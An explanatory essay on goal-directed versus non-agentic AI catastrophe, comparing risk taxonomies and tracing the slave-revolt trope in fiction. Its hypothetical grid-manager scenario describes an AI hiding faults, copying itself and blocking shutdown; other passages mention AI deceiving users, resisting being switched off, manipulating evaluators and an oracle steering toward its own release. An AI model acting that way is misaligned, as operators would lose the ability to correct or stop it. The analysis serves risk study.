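# Goal-directed and non-agentic scenarios of AI catastrophe

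## What does it mean for an AI system to pursue goals?

An AI catastrophe is a civilisation-scale disaster in which artificial intelligence is a central cause. Writers describe two broad kinds. In goal-directed scenarios, an AI system pursues an aim and harms people because they are in its way or because it takes what they need. Non-agentic scenarios don't require any AI system to have an aim. They include people misusing a capable tool, an automated process failing, and many systems together changing society in ways nobody chose. The two kinds call for different precautions, so it matters what it means for an AI system to have an aim.

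In a hypothetical future, a single AI system runs most of the world's electricity networks. It has come to pursue one aim, to keep control of them, and it predicts that the operators will replace it in the spring. Over the winter it hides faults from them, copies itself into the power stations' control computers, and schedules maintenance so that no crew can run a station by hand. When the operators try to disconnect it, it cuts the power and blocks every restart. Water pumps stop, then food deliveries stop, and the societies that depended on them never recover.

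In another version of this scenario, the same networks have a forecasting program in place of the manager, and it only predicts the next day's demand for electricity. Other software turns its numbers into instructions for the power stations, and the companies laid off the engineers who used to check them long ago. One winter, the weather is unlike anything in the program's training data, and the forecast is far too low. Power stations shut down one after another, and restarting them takes fuel and communications that themselves need electricity. The pumps and deliveries stop, and again the societies never recover.

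Both stories end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including permanent loss of control over its own future. This is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, restated in *Existential Risk*. Only the manager story is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against its will. In the forecaster story, people lose control and nothing else gains it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defends this possibility in general terms.

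The manager is also misaligned, meaning that its goals or behaviour don't match what its developers or users intend. Some writers use the word more broadly than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) applies it to an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and ruin them, simply because nobody had intended such output. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) reserves it for unintended behaviour caused by a problem with a system's objectives, so under that definition a system without objectives cannot be misaligned, even if it malfunctions.

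Carlsmith also explains why the difference between the stories might matter to people trying to stop the disaster. Nuclear contamination spreads and is hard to clean up, but it does not work against the people cleaning it up, as a capable system with a conflicting aim would. Carlsmith infers that people could more easily notice and contain harm from systems that do not seek power. That seems right for slow failures, but less obviously right for a failure that destroys the means of repair within a day.

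### Agents, tools and oracles

An agent is a system that selects its actions because of their expected effect on some outcome, and does so across varied circumstances. That outcome is the agent's goal. A delivery driver who finds a bridge closed takes another road because the parcel still has to arrive. The grid manager hides faults because hiding them keeps it in place, and it would try something else if that stopped working. Water running downhill also reaches the sea by many routes, but it isn't an agent because nothing in it compares them.

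A non-agentic system produces outputs such as predictions or designs without selecting them to bring about anything in the world. For example, a forecasting program for a power grid would output the same number regardless of that number's effect on the grid. Two proposed types of advanced AI are intended to be non-agentic. A tool AI would carry out a bounded function, such as designing a protein, and leave people to choose what to do with the result. An oracle AI would only answer questions.

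Carlsmith allows that a system that can only answer questions may still be an agent. It might, for instance, choose its answers for their effect on readers. Software that writes an excellent business plan on request, however, is planning in Carlsmith's sense only if it writes the plan to promote an objective of its own. In commercial use, "agent" describes a type of product. Bengio and colleagues define an "AI agent" as a system that performs complex tasks, uses tools and pursues goals with little or no human oversight. This definition leaves open whose goals the system pursues.

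### What a goal is

Philosophers often explain what people do by pairing a belief with a desire. A woman takes an umbrella because she wants to stay dry and believes that it will rain. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that such a pair both explains the action and causes it. Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that this account leaves out intention, which plays a role that desire cannot. The woman may also want to stay in bed, and she can resist that desire. But once she intends to catch the early train, she treats the decision as settled unless she finds a reason to reconsider, and she forms further intentions to set an alarm and buy a ticket.

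These parts have rough counterparts in software. The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defines a belief as a state that represents how things are, and a desire as one that represents how they should be or ranks the possibilities. A chess program has a record of the position, a way of scoring positions, and a chosen line of play. One can also imagine a system that has a detailed model of the world and a rating for every outcome, but nothing that commits it to a course of action. It would have something like beliefs and desires but no intentions.

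Do machines really have goals, or do people only talk as if they did? Realists hold that a goal is an internal state that causes behaviour. On List's account, a state causes an action if the system would not have acted that way without the state, and would still act that way with it in other similar circumstances. In principle, an engineer could test this on a neural network by finding the state that seems to encode the goal, altering it, and watching whether the behaviour changes.

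Taking Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" means predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett defines an intentional system as any system that this method predicts "usefully and voluminously", whatever its internal workings. The qualifier rules out objects like lecterns. Anyone can predict a lectern's behavior by supposing that it wants to stay where it is, but the supposition adds nothing to what people already knew. With a strong chess program, it adds a great deal. An opponent who has never seen the code can predict that the program will take an undefended queen, but would get nowhere by tracing currents through the chips.

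List keeps Dennett's test but treats predictive success as evidence of real agency rather than as agency by definition. Similarly, the success of explanations that invoke gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

Both views are harder to apply to language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that the intentional stance works best when the observer already knows either the drives or the beliefs behind a behavior. We know that dogs want food, so we can infer what a dog believes about an unattended plate from what it does nearby. With a language model, the observer is unsure of both, and many combinations of drives and beliefs fit the same transcript. People are also quick to see goals where there are none. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which simple patterns of motion were enough to give viewers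 an impression of intention. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) finds that many studies of AI "scheming" describe models in terms of beliefs and preferences that the results do not justify.

We can predict a system's behaviour well and still not know its goal. A system with a harmful objective may behave helpfully as long as helpfulness serves that objective. This worry motivates recent attempts to measure goal-directedness from a system's internals as well as its behaviour, such as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026).

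Looking inside the system is also difficult, because somebody must first decide which internal pattern counts as a goal. List cites work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual neurons in language models that encode positions in space and time. That looks like part of a belief, but there is no comparable agreement about what a desire would look like inside a model. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness has no objective measure, and that any score measures only how well some formal model fits the system.

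Carlsmith uses a looser standard, under which a system counts as planning if it does something close enough to planning that predictions based on treating it as a planner are accurate. This is probably all a risk analyst needs to forecast what a system will do. The realist's question matters again when the analyst wants to prevent harm, since developers would much rather find a bad goal before the system acts on it than infer the goal afterwards.

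### From the thermostat upwards

Goal-directedness comes in degrees, usually illustrated with a thermostat. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022; "x-risk" is short for existential risk) starts with an ordinary thermostat and improves it in steps. A better model has a cleverer rule for adjusting the heat, and the next also controls the windows. A much more goal-directed version takes every well-priced opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. It upgrades the house, pays for research, and eventually builds a mining empire.

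Carlsmith places ordinary thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling down hills below the threshold for planning. A forest fire tends to produce more burnt forest, and does so fairly robustly, but it has no model of the forest and does not compare alternatives.

The perfect maximiser at the far end of Grace's spectrum always does whatever best serves one fixed measure of value. No physical system could do the necessary computation, so Grace calls every real thing that pushes towards a goal, including a person, a "pseudo-agent". Grace's example of a very weak pseudo-agent is a machine made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", that together keep a house tidy. The machine would be reliable and useful, but it would never look for strange new ways to tidy the house, and it would have no tendency to make itself more consistent. Grace suspects that these traits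 are separate dimensions, and that calling a system "more agentic" conflates them.

### Whose goal?

"The AI's goal" can mean several different things. One is its design objective, which is what developers select the system to succeed at. A system can succeed without understanding this objective. Evolution favoured ants that keep their colony alive, but an ant does not need to aim at the colony's survival. Similarly, a trading program could make money through well-trained responses without representing profit or planning for it.

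A user gives the system a goal later, through an instruction such as to fix a bug or book a flight. The system may plan extensively to achieve it during the task and have no objective before or after, a possibility Carlsmith deliberately leaves open. The system's own goal is whatever outcome actually guides its choice of actions, and that outcome may differ from what the developers and the user intended.

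Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which the objective the designers intended was not what guided the agent. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Fetching the coin and going to that spot had earned the same reward during training, so the researchers could not have told the two apart by watching the agent then. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The experiment does not show whether the agent had the *goal* of reaching the spot or only a habit of moving that way.

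Goal misspecification occurs at an earlier step, when developers set an objective that poorly represents the one they intend. In another experiment that Bengio and colleagues report, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making them better at answering correctly.

### Consciousness, malice and autonomy

Pursuing goals in this sense does not require consciousness. The definitions involve representations, rankings and choices, all of which a chess program can have whether or not it is conscious. Someone who thinks machines cannot have experiences can therefore still expect them to pursue goals.

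Conflict also doesn't require malice. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Their goals are compatible in principle, since everything could be a red cube. But if both projects might fail for lack of energy, the two people become rivals, even though neither wishes the other harm.

Autonomy is harder to distinguish from goal-directedness, partly because usage varies. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes agency as the capacity to act without external direction or control. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) usefully separates agency from autonomy. Its example is a program that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day, which gives it a great deal of autonomy and very little agency. The forecaster in the power-grid story was just as autonomous. Conversely,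 a system that plans cleverly towards a distant outcome but asks permission before each step is strongly goal-directed and hardly autonomous.

### Carlsmith's three properties

Carlsmith's six-premise argument for existential risk begins with three properties that a system needs, in addition to a goal, to threaten humanity by seeking power. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, political strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make plans that serve some objective, and carrying them out. Strategic awareness means having a model good enough to predict fairly accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. A system with this awareness could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing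 power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and would use those predictions when planning.

Carlsmith's own examples date from 2021. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, counted as a planner but had no strategic awareness, because its model of the world ended at the edge of the board. The same tests give roughly these results for four more familiar systems in 2026:

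| System | Advanced capability | Agentic planning | Strategic awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | In some fields, for the strongest models | Can plan; unclear how far plans drive its answers | Has the knowledge; unclear whether it uses it |
| Coding agent | In some fields, for the strongest models | Yes, within its task | Has the knowledge; may or may not use it in a plan |
| Weather model | Only in forecasting | No | No |
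| Market | In setting prices and allocating goods | No plan of its own | Only in the heads of its traders |

The chatbot and the coding agent may run on the same language model. They differ in the software around it, which lets the coding agent act, see the result and revise its next step. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith notes that a model that can plan does not necessarily produce a given output by following a plan. He also judges that existing AI agents already meet many of the conditions for seeking power.

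A market is made up of planners, many of whom understand how useful power is, and it moves resources on a larger scale than any of them could manage. Some philosophers treat firms and states as agents in their own right, but a market has no common plan to attribute to it.

### Which goals are dangerous

A system could have all three properties and still have a goal that gives it no use for power. This depends partly on whether the goal concerns outcomes. "Tell no lies" restricts a system's own conduct, and a system can satisfy it by keeping quiet. If the goal is instead "Let there be as few lies in the world as possible", influence over other speakers would help the system achieve it.

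The time horizon of a system's goals also matters. In Carlsmith's example, a system with a coding task due in ten minutes might benefit from a large amount of stolen computing power, but it has no time to steal it. A system helping a company grow over five years would have plenty of time. Developers may also give a system long-term goals by accident. Carlsmith suggests that a system that has learned to be "harmless" might interpret this as reducing harm everywhere, into the distant future.

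Goals also differ in scope. If a few resources can fully satisfy a goal, the system has little reason to take more. If the goal covers the whole world, or always leaves room for improvement, the system has a reason to take almost anything. This can be true even of a goal about something small. Grace's extreme thermostat has a goal that concerns only one room, but it builds its mining empire anyway because it never stops looking for ways to hold the temperature.

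An AI system that cares about long-term, wide-ranging outcomes might still not find it worthwhile to seize power. Carlsmith compares it to an employee who could try to steal about $10 million from her company, with even odds of getting away with it. She may decide not to because she likes her job, objects to lying and stealing, or dreads being caught more than she wants to be rich. An AI system's choice would depend on similar considerations, including how good its best alternative is and how badly it would rate a failed attempt.

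## How do classifications of AI catastrophe separate systems with goals from systems without?

Researchers have published dozens of classifications of AI risk, but few of the well-known ones sort risks mainly by whether the AI system has a goal. They more often sort by who caused the harm or whether anyone intended it, so a reader usually has to infer the difference between the grid manager and the forecaster from those categories. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) has so far collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

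Classifying one imaginary disaster under several schemes helps to compare them. Two rival states with nuclear weapons each rely on an AI adviser. Each adviser is a non-agentic program, with no goals of its own, that takes in satellite images and intercepted messages and outputs a probability that the other side is about to attack. Both are badly overconfident. When they give a probability of 95 per cent, an attack is coming perhaps half the time. During a border dispute, one adviser rates an attack as nearly certain, and its government puts its missiles on alert. The rival's adviser interprets the alert as preparation for a strike and also rates an attack as nearly certain. One government launches, and the other retaliates.

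### Sorting by power and agency

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to sorting by goals. They cover only disasters that would kill everyone or end civilisation, and arrange them in a table by the AI's power and the location of agency. They expect AI's power to grow with time, so a scenario's power level also roughly indicates how long people have to prepare. They include the location of agency because it shows whether to aim prevention at scientists, states, society as a whole, or the AI itself.

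There are three main levels of power. Narrow AI is effective in particular domains, such as driving or finding software vulnerabilities. Young AI is slightly above human level and has begun to improve itself, but its creators could still shut it down. Mature AI has already taken over the Earth.

The agency axis builds on work by Phil Torres, whose *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology* (2016) argued that analysts need a taxonomy of the people who might start a catastrophe, since tools do not cause global disasters, with "one or two exceptions", unless an agent uses them. Torres's basic division was between error and terror, with terror being the work of agents who want to kill everyone. Turchin and Denkenberger add people who accept a small chance of disaster for personal gain, like a scientist who runs a dangerous experiment in the hope of fame. They also add disasters that come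 from many agents interacting, as in an arms race, and the AI itself, which "gradually becomes an agent" as it grows more capable.

Most of their examples appear below, with their rows and columns swapped and the two higher levels of power merged:

| Location of agency | Narrow AI | Young or mature AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Accident in critical infrastructure; wrong command to a robot army | |
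| Human terror | AI used in dangerous biotechnology; swarms of killer drones | |
| Humans taking risks for gain | Narrow AI gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage; early adoption of untested AI | |
| AI's errors and bugs | Self-improving ransomware | An AI that runs the world halts |
| AI not aligned with human values | | AI kills humans for world domination; AI turns everything into paperclips |
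| AI wrongly aligned | | AI told to maximise happiness fills the universe with smiley faces |
| AI aligned with malevolent people | | Doomsday weapon for global blackmail; AI built to be evil |
| Many agents interacting | Mass unemployment; an economy that runs without people | Robots replace humans; cold war between two AIs |
| No agency | Tool or oracle AI: progress on other weapons of mass destruction; a super-addictive drug. Absent AI: other catastrophic risks go uncontrolled | Simulations without consciousness replace humans |

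All the examples of purely human agency involve narrow AI, and almost all the examples of AI agency involve something stronger. The table is therefore also a forecast that responsibility will pass from people to machines as the machines improve. That may be right, but the axes don't require it, because an operator could also give a disastrous command to a very powerful AI.

The "no agency" heading covers two different situations. In one, a tool or oracle AI goes wrong, for example by making a prediction that looks good but turns out to be bad. In the other, a catastrophe happens because no AI was there to prevent it. Turchin and Denkenberger think that superintelligent AI may be the best hope of controlling mature biotechnology, so on their view a long delay in building it is a danger.

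They also warn that tool and oracle AI are only "supposedly" non-agential and might develop some form of agency. An oracle restricted to short pieces of text could give advice that seems helpful but leads, through a remote chain of consequences, to its own release. They retell a 1963 story by the novelist Stanisław Lem in which people ask an oracle how to stop population growth. It recommends a certain toothpaste and, separately, a treatment for baldness. Each activates a gene, and the two genes are dangerous only in combination. The oracle is searching for the best solution to the problem it was given, without ill will toward anyone. But if it chose the toothpaste for its effect on the population, it was an agent during that task, which Carlsmith allows is possible for a question-answering system.

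The two nuclear advisers clearly belong at the level of narrow AI, but more than one column fits them. "Tool AI, oracle AI" fits because both programs made wrong predictions. "Early adoption of untested AI" also fits, and would make the war a case of human risk-taking. The column for many agents fits too, because the escalation involved two states. Turchin and Denkenberger discuss nuclear systems separately, noting that computer mistakes were a main cause of past near misses and that quick human intervention stopped them, as when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov stepped in during a false alarm in 1983. If the advisers' governments had removed a post like Petrov's, human error could also fit.

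Their rule for such cases is to find the main contributor and focus prevention on it. They don't fully follow it. They list a fatal self-driving car crash under human error because the safety driver was not watching the road, but a few paragraphs later they name the software's recognition of pedestrians as the thing to improve.

### Sorting by cause

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015), an earlier scheme, classifies AI systems by how and when they became dangerous. The cause can be a deliberate act, a mistake, the environment, or the system's changes to itself. Each can occur before or after deployment, which gives eight categories. A hacker who flips one sign in the software of a cancer-curing system, so that it maximises cases of cancer, is a deliberate cause after deployment. Environmental causes include a cosmic ray that flips a bit in the hardware after deployment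 and, hypothetically, a harmful AI extracted from an alien radio signal, which would fall before deployment.

In Yampolskiy's classification, "on purpose" refers to people's purposes, so the same cell can include a robot soldier that plans its attacks and a simple classifier that somebody has sabotaged with false training data. The system's own goals matter more in the last category, where a self-improving system comes to pursue its own aims, but Yampolskiy also mentions them under mistakes. There he writes that even a tool AI could become extremely dangerous if it tried to get more computing resources "at any cost", though such a system would no longer be a tool in the sense used here. The same cell also includes a program that transcribes "recognize speech" as "wreck a nice beach", an error that requires no goals.

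In Yampolskiy's classification, the nuclear advisers' overconfidence counts as a mistake. It arose before deployment if it came from training, though an undetected fault in a deployed system also counts as a mistake after deployment. Yampolskiy mentions groups of AI systems that are safe apart but dangerous together, under systems that change themselves. However, he means systems that collaborate, and the two advisers never communicate. The classification has no cell for the hostility between the states, without which two bad estimates would have done little harm.

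*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists four sources of risk, each with its own type of cause: malicious use (intentional), an AI race (environmental or structural), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). These causes are nearly the same as Yampolskiy's four, but Yampolskiy used "environmental" for cosmic rays and alien signals, while Hendrycks and colleagues use it for the competition that pushes companies and armed forces to deploy unsafe systems or hand over control to them.

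Only one of the four categories, rogue AI, is about systems that pursue the wrong aims or seek power. Goal-directed systems also appear in other categories, so the number of categories doesn't show how much of the danger comes from them. Malicious use includes people deliberately releasing uncontrolled AI agents. The AI race category includes natural selection among AI systems, which might favour selfish traits until the systems displace humanity. In both cases the harm may come from an agent, but it is classified under the human decision or competitive pressure that produced it.

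In Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, the advisers' war fits most naturally under the AI race, which includes military accidents that spiral out of control before anyone can intervene. It also fits under organisational risk, their category for disasters like Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, because a defence ministry that never tests its adviser's estimates has failed in a similar way. The ministry bought the adviser in a hurry because of the race, and its safety culture was too weak for anyone to notice what was wrong with it.

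### Sorting by accountability

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's *TASRA* (2023) classifies societal-scale risks by accountability, using a decision tree based on whose actions led to the risk, whether those people were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. The method comes from fault trees, the branching diagrams engineers use to check that they have covered every way a system can fail. If the branches at each step cover all the possibilities, so do the final categories. Critch and Russell point out that being exhaustive is not enough to make a classification useful, since sorting disasters by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also be exhaustive.

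Their tree has six types. In the first, responsibility is so diffuse that no one institution is mainly to blame. In the second, a technology's effects are bigger than its creators expected, and in the third, they are worse than expected. The fourth is wilful indifference, where the creators don't care about the harm. The last two are weaponisation by criminals and by states.

None of the branches concerns what the AI system is trying to do. Critch and Russell's "worse than expected" type includes AI systems that deceive their users or resist being turned off. It also includes a story about an email assistant that learns to make its users nervous, because they send its suggested replies more often when its explanations have that effect. Over some years, people become distrustful of one another. This grouping makes sense for accountability, since in each case a company released a product that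 did harm it had not planned. But whether the product will resist being switched off matters a great deal to someone deciding how to do it.

Another story of this type resembles the advisers' war. Neighbouring governments use software from a single company to negotiate treaties. The software learns to keep officials engaged by settling small disputes while making the overall agreements more complicated. Trade declines, and wars become more frequent. The advisers' war itself could be classified in three ways, even with identical programs, advice and missiles. If one company had sold both nuclear advisers, the war would belong here as well. If two companies built them independently, no single creator is responsible for the combination, so the war is a case of diffuse responsibility. If the makers knew about the programs' overconfidence and sold them anyway, it looks like wilful indifference.

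Critch and Russell criticise Yampolskiy's scheme for assuming that an AI system's creators share one intention, which may not exist when several systems with different objectives interact. The criticism seems right, and the two advisers illustrate it well. Their own solution is modest, because they describe the diffuse type as a "hedge" in case the other five types are not exhaustive.

### Sorting by remedy

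Hendrycks and colleagues' labels are close to a four-way split into intentional, structural, accidental and agentic risk, where "agentic" means that the danger comes from the AI system's own pursuit of a goal. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the nearly equivalent categories of misuse, structural risks, mistakes and misalignment. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people.) The paper groups risks by the factors that affect how people would reduce them. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment, where the system does things that it knows its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system causes harm without realising it.

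Whether a harm counts as misalignment or a mistake therefore depends on what the system knows. This distinction is close to the one between goal-directed and non-agentic systems, but not identical, because even a strongly goal-directed system can do harm by accident. Grace's extreme thermostat, for example, might not know that anyone objects to the mining empire.

The DeepMind scheme defines structural risks more strictly than most others do, as harms that would not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. In the case of the two nuclear advisers, the war was the result of a mistake if correcting one program would have kept its government calm and let the crisis pass. It was structural if, whichever program engineers corrected, the other government would still have launched. This test is clear in principle, but applying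 it means judging what two panicking governments would have done in a crisis that never took place.

The classification also affects which risks get the most effort. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It describes structural risks as a much bigger category in which each risk often needs its own approach. A nuclear war caused by two programs without goals is a mistake or a structural risk, so it falls outside the paper's main focus, though according to the paper some of its technical work would help there too.

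*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools that AI agents can call, groups mistakes and misalignment together as erroneous or unintended actions. That may be reasonable for someone deciding which tools to give an agent, because an agent that cannot move money can't do so either by mistake or deliberately. The study describes structural risks from agents as still mostly theoretical as of March 2026, but gives a reason to expect them, which is that systems with similar training tend to act alike. For example, two AI systems advising on nuclear decisions, if trained on similar data, could easily become overconfident about the same ambiguous signals at around the same time.

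*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts risks by primary responsibility into only three categories: misuse, misalignment and systemic risk. It treats accidents and races as "amplifiers" that make all three worse. Under this scheme, the advisers' war counts as systemic, with a race and an accident making it more likely. The forecaster's blackout from the previous section would probably count as systemic too, because it was a cascading failure of infrastructure, even though it began with one bad number from one program.

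### Profiles in place of boxes

If a disaster fits several boxes, one answer is to give up on boxes. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes each risk along seven dimensions. The advisers' war would have roughly this profile:

- **Intent:** unintentional, since nobody was trying to cause a nuclear war.
- **Competency:** incompetent. The programs failed at something people wanted, as opposed to succeeding at something people did not want.
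- **Entity:** a combination of humans and AI.
- **Polarity:** multi-agent, because the harm came from an interaction and not from one party.
- **Linearity:** non-linear, because each alarm fed the next.
- **Reach:** external, since the war would also kill people in countries that had no part in it.
- **Order:** arguably first-order, as the war followed directly from the use of the advisers.

Of the six catastrophic risks that Chin profiles, geopolitical risk is the closest match to the example, because it is also unintentional, non-linear and external. The two differ on the last dimension. Chin's geopolitical risk is a second-order effect, in which the race to develop AI raises tensions that lead to war, whatever the AI systems themselves do. In the example, the systems' output sets off the crisis. The profile makes this difference easy to see, while a single category called "geopolitical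 risk" would have hidden it.

None of Chin's seven dimensions records whether the system has a goal. "Entity" records whether humans or AI caused the harm, and the forecaster and the grid manager would both count as AI. "Intent" doesn't reliably separate them either. Chin marks it as variable for a sudden AI takeover because the AI need not be intentional, only competent enough to make and carry out plans. Under the definition used here, such a system is goal-directed. Goals do come up in Chin's list of remedies, which includes developing non-agentic AI as one response to risks that AI systems cause.

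Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective and that the profiles include no probabilities or degrees of severity. The profiles can also be inconsistent. The detailed entry for gradual loss of control lists competency and order as variable, but the summary table lists the scenario as competent and first-order.

### Overlaps and gaps

Slattery and colleagues found a trade-off across the schemes they reviewed. Many authors aim for full coverage and let their categories overlap, while others keep the list short and leave risks out. Several authors admit the overlap. Yampolskiy put each problem in the category where it was most likely to occur but noted that most would fit in more than one, and Grey and Segerie expect most real cases to be mixtures. Omissions are harder to notice. Only 7 per cent of the frameworks in the repository include risks from interactions between multiple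 AI systems, and such interactions were half of what went wrong with the advisers.

The repository's causal scheme, adapted from Yampolskiy's, attributes 42 per cent of risks to AI systems and 38 per cent to humans. Another 21 per cent are "other", because the cause was unclear or lay in the interaction between people and AI. The AI category covers any harmful "decision or action" by an AI system, which could include a bad forecast, so the 42 per cent cannot be read as the share of risks that involve AI agents. The scheme also defines intentional risks as expected outcomes of "pursuing a goal" and unintentional risks as unexpected ones. When a non-agentic program fails, the goal must be somebody else's, and the coding does not record whose. The repository's second scheme, which sorts risks by type of harm, draws the distinction more clearly because it has separate entries for AI that pursues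 its own goals and for AI that lacks capability or robustness.

Much of the disagreement arises because what caused a catastrophe, who is to blame for it and what would help prevent it are separate questions. The advisers' war was caused by overconfidence in two programs and by a feedback loop in which each side's alarm increased the other's. The culprits might be the officials who trusted the programs or the companies that sold them. An effective remedy might be a telephone line between the two capitals, which would have helped even if the programs were never fixed and nobody was blamed. Someone using a scheme designed to assign responsibility might overlook that remedy. Other schemes address different questions. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Atoosa Kasirzadeh, 2024) separates decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones, and *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne,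 2026) classifies the ways humanity might survive.

### Why "no agency" becomes the leftover category

Some classifications do put goals at the centre. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds two main pathways to extinction in the literature. One is AI that pursues goals against human interests, which the paper calls the more prominent concern, and the other is accidents and misuse. The paper explains the goal-directed pathway step by step, from the difficulty of specifying what people want to an AI that resists correction. Its account of accidents and misuse is almost entirely about people making biological and chemical weapons. The nuclear advisers would belong under accidents, which the paper covers only briefly.

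Sam Clarke's *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* (2022) is organized similarly. Misaligned, power-seeking AI has its own branch, and most of the rest covers AI that makes other dangers worse. Clarke includes something very like the advisers' war, in which automated military decisions lead to rapid, unintended escalation, but classifies it as a risk factor, meaning that the war would leave humanity less able to deal with other threats. If the war itself caused extinction or a collapse without recovery, Clarke would move it to another branch, even if the two programs and their advice were the same.

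In both schemes, the goal-directed scenarios share a mechanism, while the rest are grouped together only because they lack it. This weakness is more obvious in Turchin and Denkenberger's "no agency" heading, which covers both a faulty oracle and a failure to build AI at all. These have almost nothing in common, and the precautions against them may even conflict, since caution about building AI reduces the first danger and, in their view, increases the second.

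Analysts also tend to put catastrophes caused by non-agentic systems in other categories. People built, bought or believed nearly every such system, so an analyst who starts by looking for agents will usually find one and classify the disaster as human error, recklessness or an arms race. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a fully automated market economy as a "non-agential" superintelligence in their text, but their table lists it under the interaction of many agents. Only the cases where no other agent can be blamed stay under "no agency", which makes non-agentic catastrophes look rarer and stranger than they are.

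Analysts also have a practical reason to focus on the people around a system. They locate agency partly to decide whom to regulate, deter or retrain, and nobody can deter a forecasting program. But this focus leaves out the program's lack of goals, which by Carlsmith's reasoning makes the harm easier to notice and contain. Checking the two nuclear advisory programs' past estimates against what happened could have exposed their overconfidence, because neither had goals that hiding it would serve. An analyst could keep both facts by recording separately which people made the decisions and how far the system chose its outputs for their effects.

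## Why is AI takeover so often described as a slave revolt?

In the best-known story about dangerous AI, machines built as servants rise up against their makers. The grid manager's behavior looks similar when it takes the electricity networks from their operators, but it bears them no grudge, and nobody had mistreated it. The uprising story is older than the electronic computer and still shapes how people picture an AI takeover. Some people reject the technical argument that AI could take over because they think it is the same story.

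### From serfs to Cylons

The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*), a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, who credited the word to his brother Josef. In Czech, *robota* means the forced labour that serfs owed their lords, and it derives from *rab*, meaning "slave". The factory in the play assembles its robots from synthetic flesh, and they look so human that a visitor, Helena, refuses to believe the manager's secretary is one.

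Helena represents the League of Humanity, which wants to free the robots, and she asks the factory to pay them. The managers answer that robots do not "like" anything. Ten years later the robots revolt and kill everyone except Alquist, the head of construction, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. The robots then beg him to rediscover the formula for making more of them, because Helena has burned it and they have killed the people who might have reconstructed it. A system that chose its actions for their long-term effects would have secured the formula before revolting.

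Stories of artificial servants go back much further. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* begins with the *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus forges golden women to help him around his workshop. In a 2018 article for The Conversation, Beth Singler, who studies popular ideas about AI, adds the golem of Jewish mysticism and the angels and demons that sixteenth-century magicians tried to summon in a special language. A mistake in that language could supposedly leave the spirit beyond control and kill the magician, a danger closer to a faulty instruction than to a revolt.

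Singler argues that the relationship between master and slave now dominates accounts of AI, and that *R.U.R.* influenced later uprisings such as those in the *Terminator* and *Matrix* films. The television series *Battlestar Galactica* shows how strong the pattern is. In 1978, the hostile Cylons were the machine soldiers of an extinct alien race, but when the series returned in 2003, its writers made them humanity's former servants.

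Fiction also includes takeovers without a revolt. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots ordered to serve people and guard them from harm take the order so seriously that they stop people from doing anything risky. In the novel *Colossus* (1966), a defence computer takes over the world to prevent war, the purpose its creators gave it. Both stories are about badly specified goals, and they are much closer than *R.U.R.* to what AI researchers worry about.

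### Robots and the history of slavery

Kanta Dihal's *Enslaved Minds* (2020) interprets robot uprisings in light of the long history of slave revolts, using *R.U.R.*, the film *Blade Runner* and Jo Walton's *Thessaly* novels. Dihal begins by observing that people who lived in ease have usually made an exploited underclass do the work. Giving a machine mental faculties raises many more ethical questions than giving it muscle power, because a machine with a mind might be as justified in breaking free as human slaves were. On this reading, the stories are also a way to think about how people have treated one another.

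The connection was especially close in the United States. An essay in the Seattle newspaper The Stranger traces the image's power to American slavery and class struggle, and describes enslaved people as financial assets that could think, talk, walk and work. It also discusses Haiti, where people who had defeated their masters by 1804 then had to pay an enormous debt for their freedom. According to the historian Dustin Abnet, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, the most common robot story in American science fiction of the 1920s and 1930s was one in which white men used cunning, strength and willpower to restore their authority over robots "who should be their slaves". Singler reproduces a 1950s advertisement promising that everyone would own robot "slaves" by 1965, this time without a civil war over them.

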